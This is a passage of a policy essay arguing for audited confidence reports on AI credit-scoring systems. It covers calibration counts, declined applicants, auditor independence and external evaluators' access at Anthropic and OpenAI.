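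Overruled cases are harder to handle. If an employee blocks a loan that the system approved, nobody finds out whether the employee was right. The lender can still count these cases and keep the system's original predictions. A low count is only weak evidence that the system is accurate, because busy staff may accept its decisions without much thought.

The report should also give separate results for each use and each main group of people. The SEC's class for asset-backed securities mixed mortgages with credit card debt, so readers learned little from its default rate. But a lender can divide its applicants in hundreds of ways. If it checks 40 groups, about two will fall outside a 95% interval by chance, even if the system is perfectly calibrated. The lender should therefore name the main groups in advance and test any unexpected result on the next half-year's loans. Many lenders won't be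 able to check results by ethnicity because they hold no data on it.

Each record should cover only one version of the system, since Moody's earlier record became misleading once the agency quietly relaxed its Aaa limit for CDOs. AI systems change far more often than rating standards. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that ChatGPT got new underlying models and then new uses, such as making images, in less than a year. If a provider updates its credit model every three months and a loan takes a year to judge, the lender will have replaced the version in the report several times before the figures are complete. The provider can reduce this problem by testing each new version on old applications that have known outcomes and were kept out of the training data.

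Outsiders should be able to recalculate the figures. GAO could not do this from the rating agencies' files because some of them left out defaults. A lender can't post loan records online as agencies post rating histories, because loan records are personal data, but it can publish the counts and let auditors see the records under secure conditions.

Outcome data is also more trustworthy when it comes from a third party. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *Outsider Oversight* that people are far more likely to pay the tax they owe when banks and employers report their income. Credit bureaus already keep records of people's debts, so they could report defaults in the same way.

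Municipal bond investors followed letter grades and ignored the default record behind them, so there needs to be a consequence when a provider misses its predicted figure. The regulator could require a written explanation when the actual rate is more than 20% above the prediction. If the rate for a named group is more than 50% above the prediction, staff could take over decisions about that group until the provider has fixed the system. Both measures would apply to the lender in the example.

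These limits must also apply when the actual default rate is too far below the predicted rate. Otherwise a provider could protect itself by stating a 10% risk for people whose real risk is 5%, and the lender would turn away many who would have repaid. It is better to penalize the gap between predicted and actual rates than a high error rate, because some groups of borrowers are hard to predict, and a provider that says so should not be penalized more than one that hides it.

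Finally, a named person should have to read the report and act on it. New York's hiring law relied mainly on complaints, and the city had received only two. Here the lender's head of credit risk could have 30 days to decide, in writing, whether to keep using the system, restrict it or stop. But this person often can't repair the system, because only the provider can change the model, so a named person at the provider should also have to respond.

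### The applicants who were turned down

The lender has no repayment record for the 6,000 declined applicants because it never lent to them. They are also the people who most need the protection of the high-risk rules. The lender soon notices if the system underestimates risk, because it loses money. But if the system overestimates risk and the lender refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid, the mistake never appears in the lender's accounts.

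The simplest way to estimate the missing default rate is to extrapolate from approved borrowers. They defaulted 25% more often than the system predicted, so the lender could raise its estimate for declined applicants by the same proportion, from 20% to 25%. Moody's could fairly safely make a similar assumption about withdrawn ratings, because most were withdrawn for harmless reasons. But the lender has much less reason to expect the same pattern, because it declined these applicants for looking different from the people it approved.

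Credit bureau records could show how well declined applicants repaid loans from other lenders. But this evidence covers only the people who found another loan, perhaps because the second lender knew something in their favour. That loan may also have differed in amount and interest rate from the one they were denied.

The best evidence would come from lending to a random sample of people the system would decline. Suppose the lender approves 300 such applicants with an average stated risk of 20%, and 45 of them default. The actual rate is 15%, with an interval of 11.4% to 19.5%. This suggests that the system overstated their risk, whereas extrapolation had suggested that it understated it. If a default costs the lender €2,000 on average, the experiment costs €90,000, less the interest that the other 255 borrowers pay.

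Some of the 45 will also be worse off, because a loan that someone can't repay does lasting damage to their finances. Consumer credit law may not allow such loans. A reasonable compromise is to offer small loans to people whose stated risk is just above the cut-off. The lender would then learn whether the cut-off is in the right place, though the system's highest risk estimates would remain untested. The report should include the number of applicants the system declined and how the lender estimated their risk. If the lender has no good estimate, it should write "unknown", which is more useful than a guess.

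### Where credit ratings are a poor guide

An AI provider has an even more direct interest in a good result than a rating agency, because it reports on its own product. A lender that buys the system is better placed to catch errors than investors in mortgage securities were, because it loses money when the system underestimates risk and sees missed payments every month. Those investors lost money too, but they often found out years after the rating, when it was too late to sell. This safeguard disappears when the errors hurt someone other than the buyer. For example, an employer may never notice that its hiring tool rejects good candidates, as long as enough good ones get through.

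Hiring is also where unobserved errors matter most. A lender can make a few hundred small loans to people it would normally decline and see whether they repay, but few employers would hire a random sample of rejected candidates. A confidence report on a hiring tool would therefore cover only the people who got the job. Even if 90% of them did well, the report would not show whether the tool rejected the right people.

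Predictions can also change the outcomes they predict. If the lender charges more interest to borrowers with a stated risk of 8%, the higher payments may push some of them into default, which could account for part of the 10.5% default rate in the example. In a hospital, a prediction can instead help prevent the outcome, so a correct warning that leads to early treatment can look like a false alarm. Credit ratings had this problem to some extent, since a downgrade can raise a struggling company's borrowing costs. To measure the effect, the lender could charge some randomly chosen borrowers its ordinary interest rate. At a minimum, it should record what it did in response to each prediction.

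In other respects, AI is much easier to check than a credit rating. Evidence about AAA ratings takes a decade or more to build up, while the lender in the example has more than 13,000 outcomes within 18 months.

An auditor can also repeat a test on an AI system as often as necessary. For example, the auditor could submit an invented application twice, changing only the postcode, to see whether the stated risk changes. A rating committee would remember the first application. Such tests can reveal arbitrary treatment, but they can't establish whether a stated risk of 8% is right, because an invented applicant never repays or defaults.

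Tests are also less informative when the provider knows about them in advance. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals, which patients found cleaner during inspection periods. Auditors of a credit-scoring system could avoid this by mixing their test applications with real ones.

### Who should compute and check the figure

EU lawmakers originally wanted outside bodies to do more of the assessment of high-risk systems, but they let most providers assess themselves because they did not want to overburden member states by rushing them to set up such bodies (Langenbucher, 2026, *AI Gatekeepers*).

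An outside audit is much less useful if the provider chooses and pays the auditor. In a two-year randomized trial that Raji and colleagues describe, environmental audits were more accurate when auditors were paid from a common pool instead of by the firms they audited. The researchers also assigned auditors at random and rechecked some of their readings, so payment may not explain the whole improvement. Evidence from other fields supports the same concern. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to pick a lenient one, and in a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. Rotating auditors regularly might help, although an auditor who has worked with a firm before may understand its systems better.

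Reputation is unlikely to solve the problem soon. Langenbucher points out that a new AI auditing firm has little reputation to lose, so it may do best by handing out favourable certificates. The large accounting firms have more to lose, but they may also want to sell consulting services to the companies they audit.

Even a well-known auditor can miss a fraud if it relies on the client's own documents. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, assessed the French company PIP, which was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. A patient who sued TÜV argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. German courts found that TÜV had met its obligations, while French courts found it negligent. The EU later required certifiers to make unannounced visits.

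A sensible design for credit scoring would divide the work. The lender would log every prediction as the system makes it, and a credit bureau would supply the defaults. A public body would apply the standard formula, much as ESMA does for credit ratings. The regulator would choose an auditor, pay it from a levy on providers, and have it check that the logs are complete. The provider would then have no control over the formula, the outcomes or the choice of auditor.

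Governments can leave some of the checking to private auditors. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes and found that public bodies were most involved where the risks were severe and the information sensitive, as in aviation safety and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. For advanced AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could handle tests that need only a model's inputs and outputs. A calibration check on a credit-scoring system is one such input-output test. The study compared who does the auditing in each industry but did not measure which arrangement works best.

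### What evaluators inside AI companies can see

Two AI companies recently gave outside evaluators access to their internal systems. These evaluators assess whether the most advanced models are dangerous, but they face questions about independence and access similar to those faced by evaluators who check whether a credit score is calibrated. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic does not pay METR for this work. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can make METR remove certain kinds of information.

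This power mattered in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could at least tell readers that the redactions existed and which findings depended on the redacted evidence.

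The access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

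The public wording was defensible, but an estimate with an interval would have been much more informative. METR also disagreed with part of Anthropic's assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

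OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. One critic said none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

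The approved list is a weakness. Raji and colleagues describe an analysis that found the accounting firm PwC's monitoring had missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews.

Other terms protect the assessors better. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly.

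Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. A confidence report needs a similar review. An auditor of a credit-scoring system should ask whether the provider's test cases resemble real applicants, not just recalculate its score.

All this access depends on the companies' consent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies to be a real check, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. METR's willingness to disagree in public suggests it is more than a friendly reviewer, but Gyges is right about its authority. A legal mandate could stop companies from withdrawing access, but it would not by itself supply enough competent auditors. Hugging Face's policy chief similarly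 argues in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Auditors also need something definite to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that it is premature to talk about auditing the risk of losing control of AI, because companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Credit scoring providers can make such claims much more easily. If a provider states, "We expect 480 defaults among these 12,000 loans," anyone with the records can check this without reading the provider's internal messages. Auditors need less access to check a more precise claim, so a provider could keep the details of its model confidential, as long as it was never allowed to redact the counts.

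### The case against a mandate

Small providers would find confidence reports hardest to afford. The lender in the example already tracks missed payments, so most of its extra cost would come from the random sample and the outside audit. A small provider might pay nearly as much for an audit and learn very little, because a tool that has handled 60 cases without an error could still have a true error rate of 5%. Providers with few cases could pool results from several customers using the same version, or publish their counts with a warning that the counts are too small to support a conclusion.

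A more serious objection is that a mandatory report could make people trust a system they should doubt. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claimed to be "100% accurate" across demographic groups under a method developed by the ACLU, a civil liberties organization. That claim did not address the legal actions over how the company had collected its face images. A lender could also advertise a well-calibrated system that uses data the lender should never have collected.

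A report that shows the gap between predicted and actual rates and includes an "unknown" row is harder to use as a seal of approval than a certificate. But few applicants will read two tables. Langenbucher proposes two layers of disclosure, one detailing the testing methods and standards and the other giving short certificates or scores. This would be easier to use, but readers might look only at the short score, as municipal bond investors did. A better public summary would give both rates, such as "predicted 4%, actual 5%", instead of a grade.

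Providers and lenders may also game the target. The lender in the example could close most of its overall gap by turning away every self-employed applicant. Its predicted rate would then be 3.8% and its actual rate 4.0%, but the people the report was supposed to protect would be worse off. If the lender has to publish declined applications by group, readers would at least see refusals of the self-employed jump. They still couldn't tell from a confidence report whether those refusals are fair or lawful, so separate rules are needed, along with a regulator willing to enforce them.

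Manheim and colleagues object to fixed standards in general, arguing that they multiply, contradict each other and quickly go out of date, which makes them actively harmful. They propose a permanent board to keep auditing methods current. Their argument is strong for tests of general-purpose models, which keep gaining new abilities, but weaker for a count of loan defaults, which means much the same from one year to the next. A board could update the test cases often and change the formula rarely, publishing the old and new figures together for a while after each formula change.

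These replies are fairly convincing for credit scoring, where outcomes arrive within a year or two and a third party already records them. They are much less convincing for hiring, where the most important errors may never be discovered. A regulator could reasonably start by requiring full reports for lending and similar uses. It could require providers of hiring tools to state plainly which errors nobody can observe and to run the tests that are possible, such as changing one detail of an application and seeing whether the result changes.
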